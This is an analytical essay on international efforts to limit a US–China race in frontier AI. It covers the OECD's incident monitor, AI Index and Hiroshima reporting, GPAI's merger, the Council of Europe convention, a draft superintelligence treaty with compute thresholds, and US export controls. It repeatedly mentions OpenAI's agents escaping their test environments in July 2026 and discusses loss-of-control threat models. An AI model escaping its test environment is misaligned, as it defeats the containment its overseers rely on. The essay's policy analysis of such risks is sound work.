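5. The system compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already on file, so that it does not count the same event twice.

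The OECD gives two figures for the number of cases found, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. It does not check whether the news stories are true. The models that sort the stories come from OpenAI, which may itself be the subject of one. A bigger problem for anyone worried about a race is that the monitor finds only what journalists report, so it will not pick up a near miss that a laboratory keeps quiet about. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit cases directly, but a laboratory would still have to choose to do so.

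*AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's work, finds that the number of reported incidents is rising, but not as a share of all AI-related events in the news. This could mean that AI is causing more harm simply because people use it more. Reports about biased software or faked videos, however numerous, are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe in which a frontier system escapes human control.

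The newest tool, the OECD's AI Index, scores countries on their AI capabilities and their progress in carrying out the Recommendation (OECD, 2026). It was published on 19 February 2026 and uses 28 indicators for OECD members, according to the OECD's technical paper. Statisticians make the national data comparable and estimate missing values, then convert the indicators to a common scale, weight them and combine them.

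The Index follows the OECD's five recommendations to governments, the first of which is to invest in AI research and development. It has no separate score for the principle on safety. A country could therefore improve its position by spending more on AI, as it would if it were trying to win a race. The Index was not designed to slow AI development, and a government that treats it as a league table might develop AI faster as a result.

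### What companies report under the Hiroshima framework

Unlike these tools, the Hiroshima reporting framework collects information directly from AI companies about what they do about risk. The G7 leaders started a process on advanced AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. By December, their ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor the code. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025, after a pilot in summer 2024.

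In the first version, a company answered 39 questions under seven headings: how it identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it tells users, who is responsible inside the organisation, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and what it does for society more widely. It could answer at any length. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not review or verify them. Recognition under the scheme does not certify that a company follows the code.

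The answers varied widely in length. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study of the first 24 reports, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report that Microsoft submitted 60 pages, OpenAI 30, Google 28 and Anthropic 10. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea submitted 14. Length is a crude measure, since large developers often link to documents they have already published. But links make reports harder to compare, and a company can later change the linked page.

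Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers general and difficult to verify. Companies often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave results. Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether a company did something without asking how. The companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, even though they had more staff to write the report. Customers would have struggled to identify the safer of two suppliers, which weakens the hope that companies will compete on trustworthiness.

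The study also found that filling in the report can help a company work out who is responsible for what and where its policies have gaps. This may be very useful to a small firm with few procedures, but probably less so to a frontier developer that already has a safety team.

Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May 2026, addresses some of these complaints. It separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or only use them, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. It also adds questions about AI agents and is easier for small firms to complete. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Readers can count how many companies claim to follow a practice and see what each means by it, but the OECD still does not check the answers.

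More than 50 organisations promised to report under the new version. By late November 2026, about 20 of them had done so, along with some others that had made no promise. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere have reported in 2026, and Google appears to have as well. Amazon, which reported in 2025, and Mistral have promised reports but not yet submitted them. Neither Meta, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) nor any Chinese developer has ever submitted one. The first version's rules excluded Chinese companies, because participants had to be based in an OECD or GPAI country or one that had adhered to the OECD's Recommendation.

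Participation seems to depend partly on which government is asking. Japan started the process during its G7 presidency, and nine of the 25 reports in 2025 came from Japanese organisations, while none came from French ones. In 2026 France held the presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, and by late November French organisations had supplied ten of that year's 35 reports. The American government could presumably put similar pressure on Meta and xAI. The new French participants include the operator of the Paris metro and a marketplace for freelancers, so a rising total does not necessarily mean more frontier developers are taking part.

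The new questions have already produced some useful information about AI agents. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or use agents, and 20 of those have specific practices for identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight described looking at the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This is a serious gap, and one a regulator would want to know about, because the danger in July came from what OpenAI's agents could connect to.

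However, knowing about a gap does not close it. OpenAI filed its first report 15 months before its agents escaped. The company may have taken some precautions it would otherwise have neglected, but nobody outside the company had the power to inspect its test environments or require better ones.

### How GPAI rose and lost its independence

GPAI began as a more ambitious project than any of these tools. In December 2018 France and Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, a name similar to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The following year they turned the idea into a "global partnership" of governments and experts. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) describes it as a "hyper-ambitious" attempt to reach worldwide consensus on how to develop and regulate AI.

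The United States was the last G7 country to join GPAI. Officials in the first Trump administration feared that the partnership would burden American companies with rules, but they changed their minds in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI for surveillance and control. Six years later, as White House science adviser, he warned the Security Council against global governance of AI. The two positions are consistent if one sees GPAI as a club of allies. But if the United States joined partly to oppose China, GPAI was never likely to bring the two countries together.

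Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020. The founders included all the G7 members, as well as India, Mexico and Singapore. Experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD hosted a secretariat in Paris, and centres in Montreal and Paris, later joined by one in Tokyo, supported the experts. Canada, France and Japan each pay for their own centre.

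GPAI's experts mostly wrote reports and ran pilot projects on subjects such as climate change, fair working conditions and data sharing. In 2023, a group of them argued that companies should have to provide a reliable tool for detecting a model's output before releasing the model to the public. This would have directly affected frontier developers, and most international bodies avoid proposing such conditions on release. Member governments did not have to adopt the proposal or explain why they didn't.

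GPAI's independence ended because its members could not agree on how to run it. The OECD's agreement to host the secretariat was due to expire in December 2023, and negotiations on a new one failed, so members extended the old one by six months. A working group that began with 18 members then offered the membership a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging with the OECD's own AI work, according to a paper GPAI (2024) prepared on its future. The members chose to merge and announced the decision in New Delhi on 3 July 2024.

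The merger made good practical sense. The OECD had been running one secretariat for GPAI and another for its own AI programme, with much the same purpose. Combining them saved money and cut the annual fee for countries outside the OECD from €54,000 to €20,000, which was supposed to make it easier for poorer countries to join. It also gave GPAI a stable home. But GPAI became, in the words of Science|Business, "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which countries such as India and Brazil have an equal say.

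The merged partnership now has more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Its ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI summit, and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. Their plans include live data on computing capacity and investment, more analysis of AI agents, wider use of the Hiroshima framework, a toolkit to help governments write AI policies, and a study of AI in agriculture (GPAI, 2026). None of these projects would limit frontier development.

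Saudi Arabia's admission to GPAI makes it less clear what "like-minded" means. The existing members agreed unanimously that an absolute monarchy with a poor human rights record met GPAI's condition on human rights. Perhaps they cared more about its money and its ambitions in AI. If so, the requirement to share values may be less of an obstacle to admitting China than members usually imply, and strategic rivalry may be a greater one.

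### What GPAI shows about expert bodies

GPAI never had much money. Thirty members paying €54,000 each would provide about €1.6 million a year, which would have to pay for a secretariat before any research. The expert centres had more money, but it came from their own governments, which could decide what to support. When the hosting agreement ran out, the experts had no independent income to carry on alone.

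The merger also settled who controls what the experts publish. A report can carry GPAI's name only if the Plenary approves it by consensus, so one government can block a report that all the others support. Experts may publish other work under a related label after giving members three weeks to comment, but the partnership does not fund it. The UN's Scientific Panel needs no such approval, which may be why it could publish a blunt account of the OpenAI breach so quickly. GPAI would have needed the American government's consent to publish the same account under its name.

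Neither arrangement makes governments act. GPAI's 2023 proposal on detection tools had the support of serious researchers and addressed a problem that many governments said they wanted to solve, but it still needed a legislature to take it up. The OECD's definition of AI had more effect because European lawmakers happened to be writing a law and needed a definition. Expert bodies seem to have the most influence when someone with power already wants what they produce. Few governments with power over frontier companies have yet asked for a limit on the race.

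### Where the approach falls short

China's absence from the OECD is the most obvious problem. The OECD's reports are public, so the Chinese government can read how American companies say they manage risk, but the American government receives nothing comparable from Chinese companies. This one-sided disclosure does not help two governments that each need to know whether the other is holding back. If OECD members agreed on strict limits, a member that expected China to race would have a strong reason to abandon them, as in the assurance game.

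Supporters could answer that the leading companies are mostly American, and that OECD members could slow the race between those companies while staying ahead of China. This is plausible as long as the lead is large enough, but it depends entirely on the United States. Starting with a small group makes agreement easier only if its most important members want to agree. Washington has been reluctant to do anything that might weaken its companies' commercial lead, according to Science|Business, which in 2024 called the prospect of a binding agreement "remote". Even a binding OECD Decision on frontier AI would not apply to the United States if it abstained.

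Because reporting is voluntary, the framework will also tend to attract the companies that need it least. Companies that take safety seriously lose little by reporting, and others can stay away. Meta and xAI may have good reasons for not taking part, but outsiders cannot use the framework to compare them with the companies that do.

Even with full participation, nothing in the OECD's Principles, the databases, the Index or the Hiroshima framework would limit how capable a system may be or how quickly a company may build it. A developer could follow all the Principles, report every year and still train the most powerful model it could afford. The Principles would make the race safer if companies followed them, but they were not written to stop it, and they encourage governments to invest in AI.

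### Whether measurement has to come first

Defenders of the OECD's approach can reply that nobody can limit AI capabilities without a way to measure them. If the United States and China agreed not to build systems above a certain level of capability, they would need a scale to define that level. A small group of statistically competent governments is well placed to develop shared measurements, and can start long before anyone is ready to agree on a limit.

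The OECD has started to build such a scale. It says it has drafted nine AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI against human abilities, up to full human equivalence. GPAI's planned data on computing capacity could also be useful, because the compute available to a country roughly indicates what it could train. The EU's AI Act already uses compute in this way. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models once training passes a certain number of operations, although it does not forbid them to go further.

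This is a good argument for measurement, but it does not show that limits will follow. The OECD's definition of AI became law because the European Union had the power to legislate and wanted to use it. No institution has similar power over both the United States and China. A government that opposes limits can support better measurement for years, since doing so demands little of it and measurement always needs improvement. Also, if the proposed scale stops at human equivalence, it cannot measure how far a system exceeds human ability, which an agreement on superintelligence would need to specify.

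Timing may be the harder problem. The OECD is not due to report on the Principles again until 2029, five years after the last revision. It can move faster when its members want it to, as it did when it revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. But that change of wording placed no burden on any member, while a limit on frontier AI would burden the United States more than any other member.

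## The view that only a binding agreement with inspections would stop a race

Advocates of a binding agreement start from the problem that a limit on frontier AI would require both the United States and China to give something up, and neither would comply for long unless it knew that the other was complying too. So far the UN and the OECD have produced little on AI except promises, which do not remove the incentive to race in a prisoner's dilemma. The advocates therefore want a legal limit, a way to catch violations and a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

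Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They listed eight things an international body could do about AI and judged which would help with which problem. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips got a clear "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. Building frontier AI jointly and sharing access to it got a "maybe". Setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, supporting safety research and building consensus about risks all got a "no". The "no" for building consensus seems too harsh, since shared evidence can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Still, most of what the UN and the OECD do about AI safety is work the paper marked "no".

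### Who is asking for limits

In September 2025, around the start of the UN General Assembly's annual session, the French Center for AI Safety and the think tank The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who co-chair the UN's Scientific Panel; a former head of the agency that oversees the ban on chemical weapons; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

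The organisers give examples of red lines without endorsing a particular list. Some would ban certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Others would ban building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, or that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of them. The organisers suggest that governments write the red lines into national law and that an independent body check compliance. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

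Red lines like these would rule out some of the worst outcomes, but companies could still race up to them. A company might also cross one by accident, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any binding red lines, and the framework that Guterres wants is not due until almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

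The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The institute, a non-profit, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. The first to sign included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2026). Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

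Bannon and Rice both signed the statement, which suggests that a ban could appeal to both sides of American politics. But the statement is a single sentence that doesn't mention a treaty, inspectors or penalties. Some signatories might not want Chinese officials in American data centres.

### The first binding treaty on AI

One binding treaty on AI already exists, at least on paper. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Its member states negotiated the text with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States but not China, according to Alain Berset's website. (Berset is the Council's Secretary General.)

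Governments that ratify the convention must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their duties include ensuring transparency, oversight and accountability for harm. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have chosen the first option, and Ukraine the second. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the way the treaty covers public and private users to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

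The convention's exemptions exclude most of the AI race. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely, and governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion would normally cover a company training a frontier model in its own data centre.

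*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that security exemptions recur in AI rules across the jurisdictions it covers. A treaty to stop a race could not include a blanket exemption of this kind, because each side would most suspect the other of cheating at military and intelligence sites.

The convention, the first binding treaty on AI, has not entered into force more than two years after it opened for signature, although it requires much less of governments than a treaty with inspections would. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified.

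### An inspectorate, a certificate or a joint laboratory

Ho and colleagues describe an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help countries meet them and possibly check whether they did. Its precedents include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. With such an agency, the United States could learn about Chinese laboratories without relying on China's own account, and vice versa. Ho and colleagues expect the agency to have trouble keeping its standards up to date and persuading states to join. They also think monitoring between rival great powers would be very difficult, though a shared interest in safety might help.

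*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which Robert Trager and others proposed a way to make states join an agreement. An international organisation would certify countries, not individual companies. A country would pass if its own regulators held AI developers to the agreed standards. Other countries could refuse to sell chips to countries that failed, or to buy AI products from them.

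Certifying countries would need fewer international inspectors, because national regulators would do most of the work. The trade penalty could be severe for a small country that exports software or imports all its chips. It would matter less to the United States or China, which have large home markets. A country that cut off its main supplier of AI would also hurt itself. If the United States allowed chip sales only to certified countries, most other countries would probably seek certification, but that would put no pressure on the United States to meet the standards itself.

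A joint laboratory would bring the competitors together instead of policing them. The usual precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where many countries share equipment that few could afford alone. In Ho and colleagues' version, leading researchers would get computing power and access to advanced models to work on making AI safer. But the race would continue outside the laboratory, and companies might refuse to share their models. The laboratory might also take safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

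More ambitious proposals would have governments build the most advanced AI together. That could end the race, but only if they also stopped or capped their national projects. Otherwise the joint laboratory would be one more competitor. Each government would want to check that the others had stopped or capped theirs, so this design needs inspectors too.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

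The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty that shows what inspections would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles with a commentary on each. A shorter version, presented at a conference in 2026, omits the treaty text.

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft for a situation that does not yet exist, in which American and Chinese leaders have concluded that superintelligence could kill everyone. The halt would last until researchers had learned to make superintelligence reliably safe, which could take decades. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the halt, because governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power. A government that thought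 the risk was far lower would see mostly drawbacks in a halt.

The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
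| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

For further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect, the ban would start at 10²³ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so nobody could legally repeat that run under these limits. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using them but could not improve them much.

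To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia processors widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility under constant monitoring, though owners could keep their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with a hidden cluster of that size would be slow.

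Each government would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and register them with a new Coalition Technical Body. It would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to installation. They would have few factories to watch because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, although China is building its own supply chain. Whether inspectors could find hidden chips, or tell what the declared ones were doing, is a separate technical question.

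### Why the draft restricts research

A fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 H100s two years to train today would take them eight months a year from now and about nine days in four years. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers.

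The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would ban or closely supervise work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. If a threshold still became unsafe, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the change would remain only if the United States and China agreed.

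Restricting research would keep the thresholds effective for longer, but it would mean policing ideas, which are much easier to hide than data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

A limit on training also does nothing about models that are already dangerous to use. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought running existing models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, but they warned that if this changed, a treaty would have to control use as well, with more intrusive monitoring. OpenAI was evaluating, not training, the agents that escaped in July 2026. A limit on new training would not by itself have stopped them, so the draft treaty may already need the stronger controls.

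### Who would run it

An Executive Council would appoint the head of the technical body, set policy and amend the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and all members would have to agree to every decision. Other countries could join the treaty and suggest changes, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. People who prefer the UN because it gives every country an equal vote would dislike this arrangement.

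Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but argue that the race itself is a bigger threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, between one and ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, governments would have taken on these powers long before they needed them.

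The rule that every decision must be unanimous also weakens the inspections. Any member could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site. If the council approved the request, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites and veto findings that they had broken the treaty, just as each can veto its own punishment in the UN Security Council.

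Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared sites, its own spies, and informants, to whom all members would have to offer asylum. But if one caught the other cheating, it would have to respond alone, probably by starting to race again. Between these two countries, the treaty would therefore depend on the same threat as an agreement with no enforcement, though each would probably discover cheating much sooner.

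Other countries could object that the treaty would preserve the lead of the countries now ahead. American and Chinese companies could keep running their most powerful models, while a newcomer could not legally train one as powerful. This inequality would remain but be smaller, because Scher and colleagues' proposal gives members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and anyone can download many of the existing models.

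The United States has the opposite complaint, that a halt would end its chance to extend its lead. Scher and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of a halt. The two rivals would probably find a halt easiest to accept when they were nearly level, because neither would have much of a lead to give up. But Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is also strongest then.

### States that stay out or leave

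The halt would fail if even one capable country carried on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members. If a non-member still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage or seize its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. All members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. These threats might deter a country with a weak army, but an attack on a nuclear power, or one based on faulty intelligence, could set off a different catastrophe.

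A member could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues borrowed this wording from earlier arms treaties. Before leaving, the member would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A country leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply, and nobody could easily force the United States or China to do so.

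Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft agreement. Washington and Beijing could each hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's declared chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. Either measure would make it hard even for a superpower to leave the agreement, but each government would have to let its main rival shut down computers that its own economy relied on.

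They do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they suggest starting with easier steps, such as hotlines between American and Chinese officials, an exchange of information about where large data centres are, and research on more secure chips. These would be useful even if no treaty followed. But chips would keep spreading and algorithms would keep improving, so the longer governments spent on the early steps, the harder the full treaty would be to enforce.

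## The view that staying ahead is safer than global rules

Any treaty with inspections would need the consent of the United States, but the American government rejects global rules on AI. It thinks Americans will be safer if their country stays ahead of China, and it relies mainly on export controls on chips to keep that lead. Some strategists who also distrust treaties would rely more on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give the other superintelligence.

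### What American officials have said

Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and restrictions would unfairly benefit the companies already ahead (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). But he did want international rules that would help the technology develop.

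In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces parts of it with comments from researchers at the Washington think tank. Officials wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". On this view, common standards would come from the spread of American products rather than from negotiation. The officials complained that too many efforts in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance. Michael Depp, one of the researchers, points out that the United States has proposed vague codes of its own, including one on military AI.

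Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A month later, American diplomats called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" in their *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). In November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely good, though its bad elements needed careful handling. He said his government would not allow globalist regulation of it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026).

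American policy is less absolute than these speeches suggest. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration but signed the Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China and the European Union, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It seems to object more to international control than to joint statements.

### Cheating, delay and Chinese influence

The best argument against global rules is that they would bind only the countries that obey them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that mutual restraint is implausible because armed forces want capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking. An American company that broke an international limit would risk exposure by its employees, journalists and the courts, while a Chinese company might not. This argument is strong against rules that rely on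 promises, but much weaker against a treaty with inspectors.

Delay also does harm. Speaking in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*) compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world held back for decades out of fear. He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Instead of a global fund, he offered them American loans, help for their own AI companies and a technical branch of the Peace Corps, the American government's volunteer programme.

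The nuclear comparison can also support caution, because accidents did much to turn the public against nuclear power. Janet Egan, a CNAS researcher, warns that a large AI incident could undermine public trust, stall innovation and damage American leadership. If she is right, a government that wants to win the AI race has its own reasons to prevent such an incident.

The worry about Chinese influence has some basis. At the Security Council in 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly meaning American export controls, and called for international consensus on AI rules. CSIS expects this approach to dilute American influence, but it also thinks the American withdrawal leaves a vacuum that China is ready to fill. And worry about China hardly explains the hostility to the OECD and the G7, since China belongs to neither.

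### What a lead could buy

According to the Action Plan, foreign adversaries will probably soon have models that pose risks similar to those of American frontier models. A country that is ahead can test its own models for dangerous abilities and prepare its defences before others catch up. For example, if an American model is the first to find an old flaw in widely used software, engineers can repair it before a hostile government has a model that can find it. This benefit doesn't require an agreement with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November 2026, calling the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

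A lead might also reduce the pressure to take dangerous risks. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who expect to lose a race would accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic bomb test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. A government confident of staying ahead would not have to choose between taking such a large risk and losing. But they also think the prospect of a permanent advantage could tempt states to take bigger risks.

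Even a cautious leader might not have much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads by about six months. In that time it could do more testing, but not the decades of research that safe superintelligence might need.

No single company can decide how to use the national lead either. If OpenAI spent six months on safety, it could fall behind Google or Anthropic even if China gained nothing. Only the government could make all the American companies slow down together, and the present government opposes such rules. In New Delhi, Kratsios instead pointed to American leadership, citing the nearly $700 billion that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. In July of that year, while the United States was ahead, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments. So far the country seems to have used its lead mostly to go faster.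 Defenders can reply that a later government might be more cautious, but could safely do so only if the United States still had its lead.

The United States may also struggle to keep its lead. Vance said in Paris that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their militaries and surveillance, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. Kratsios hinted that foreign breakthroughs owed something to American work. If they are right, each American advance also helps China, and better security might protect the lead more cheaply than faster development.

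### How the export controls work

The American controls concentrate on hardware because a country cannot quickly copy the factories that make advanced chips, whereas a thief can copy a model in hours. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires companies to get a licence before selling advanced AI chips, or much of the equipment for making them, to China. It also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier AI.

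The controls have not steadily tightened:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS begins the current series of controls |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered some AI models |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| By July 2025 | The administration has reversed its restriction on sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip |
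| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips, adds licence requirements for five countries and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

The administration later also allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) wanted to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence.

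"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them would reach the threshold. If each chip ran at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is optimistic, those 750 could repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3 in six to seven weeks. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for serious research without its supplier needing a licence, but not enough to train the largest models.

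BIS adds up the compute of linked data centres that share their work. A company might still rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. That would help it run existing models for many customers but would be much less useful for training a new one.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS fears that companies there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are mostly exempt if their suppliers report the sales. In February Kratsios had praised Trump for repealing a system that put partners in a second tier, and said of American-built infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." Nine months later, a Brazilian company needed Washington's permission to import chips that an American competitor in Brazil could import without it. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS had warned in 2025 that foreign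 governments were already anxious about depending on American technology.

### What the controls have done to China

The controls' effect on China's computing power is hard to measure because import figures leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. In 2025 Caleb Withers of CNAS thought smuggling was growing, and the American government probably would not have needed its new rule if renting had been rare. The controls probably still leave Chinese companies with less compute than they would otherwise have, or make them pay more for it.

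Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. He has an interest in the controls looking successful, but if he is right about the orders, China is turning down some of the computing power it could have now.

The small number of orders is also relevant to whether controls push China to make its own chips. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS warns that broad restrictions not shared by other countries can strengthen foreign competitors, because American companies lose sales that would fund research. She notes that China is already spending $43 billion to develop the machines used to make the most advanced chips. She supports controls that are narrow, enforceable and in line with those of allies.

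Supporters of tighter controls can answer that the United States relaxed its rules and China still preferred to build its own industry. Chinese officials might have wanted independence anyway. But they might also have concluded from the earlier restrictions that Washington could cut off supplies again, and a partial relaxation would not remove that fear.

Whether the controls are worthwhile depends partly on when the decisive advances in AI come. If superintelligence is a few years away, slowing China now could matter more than losing American influence over China's chip industry later. If it is decades away, China will have time to build that industry, and the United States will have lost both sales and influence.

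### The threat to sabotage a rival's project

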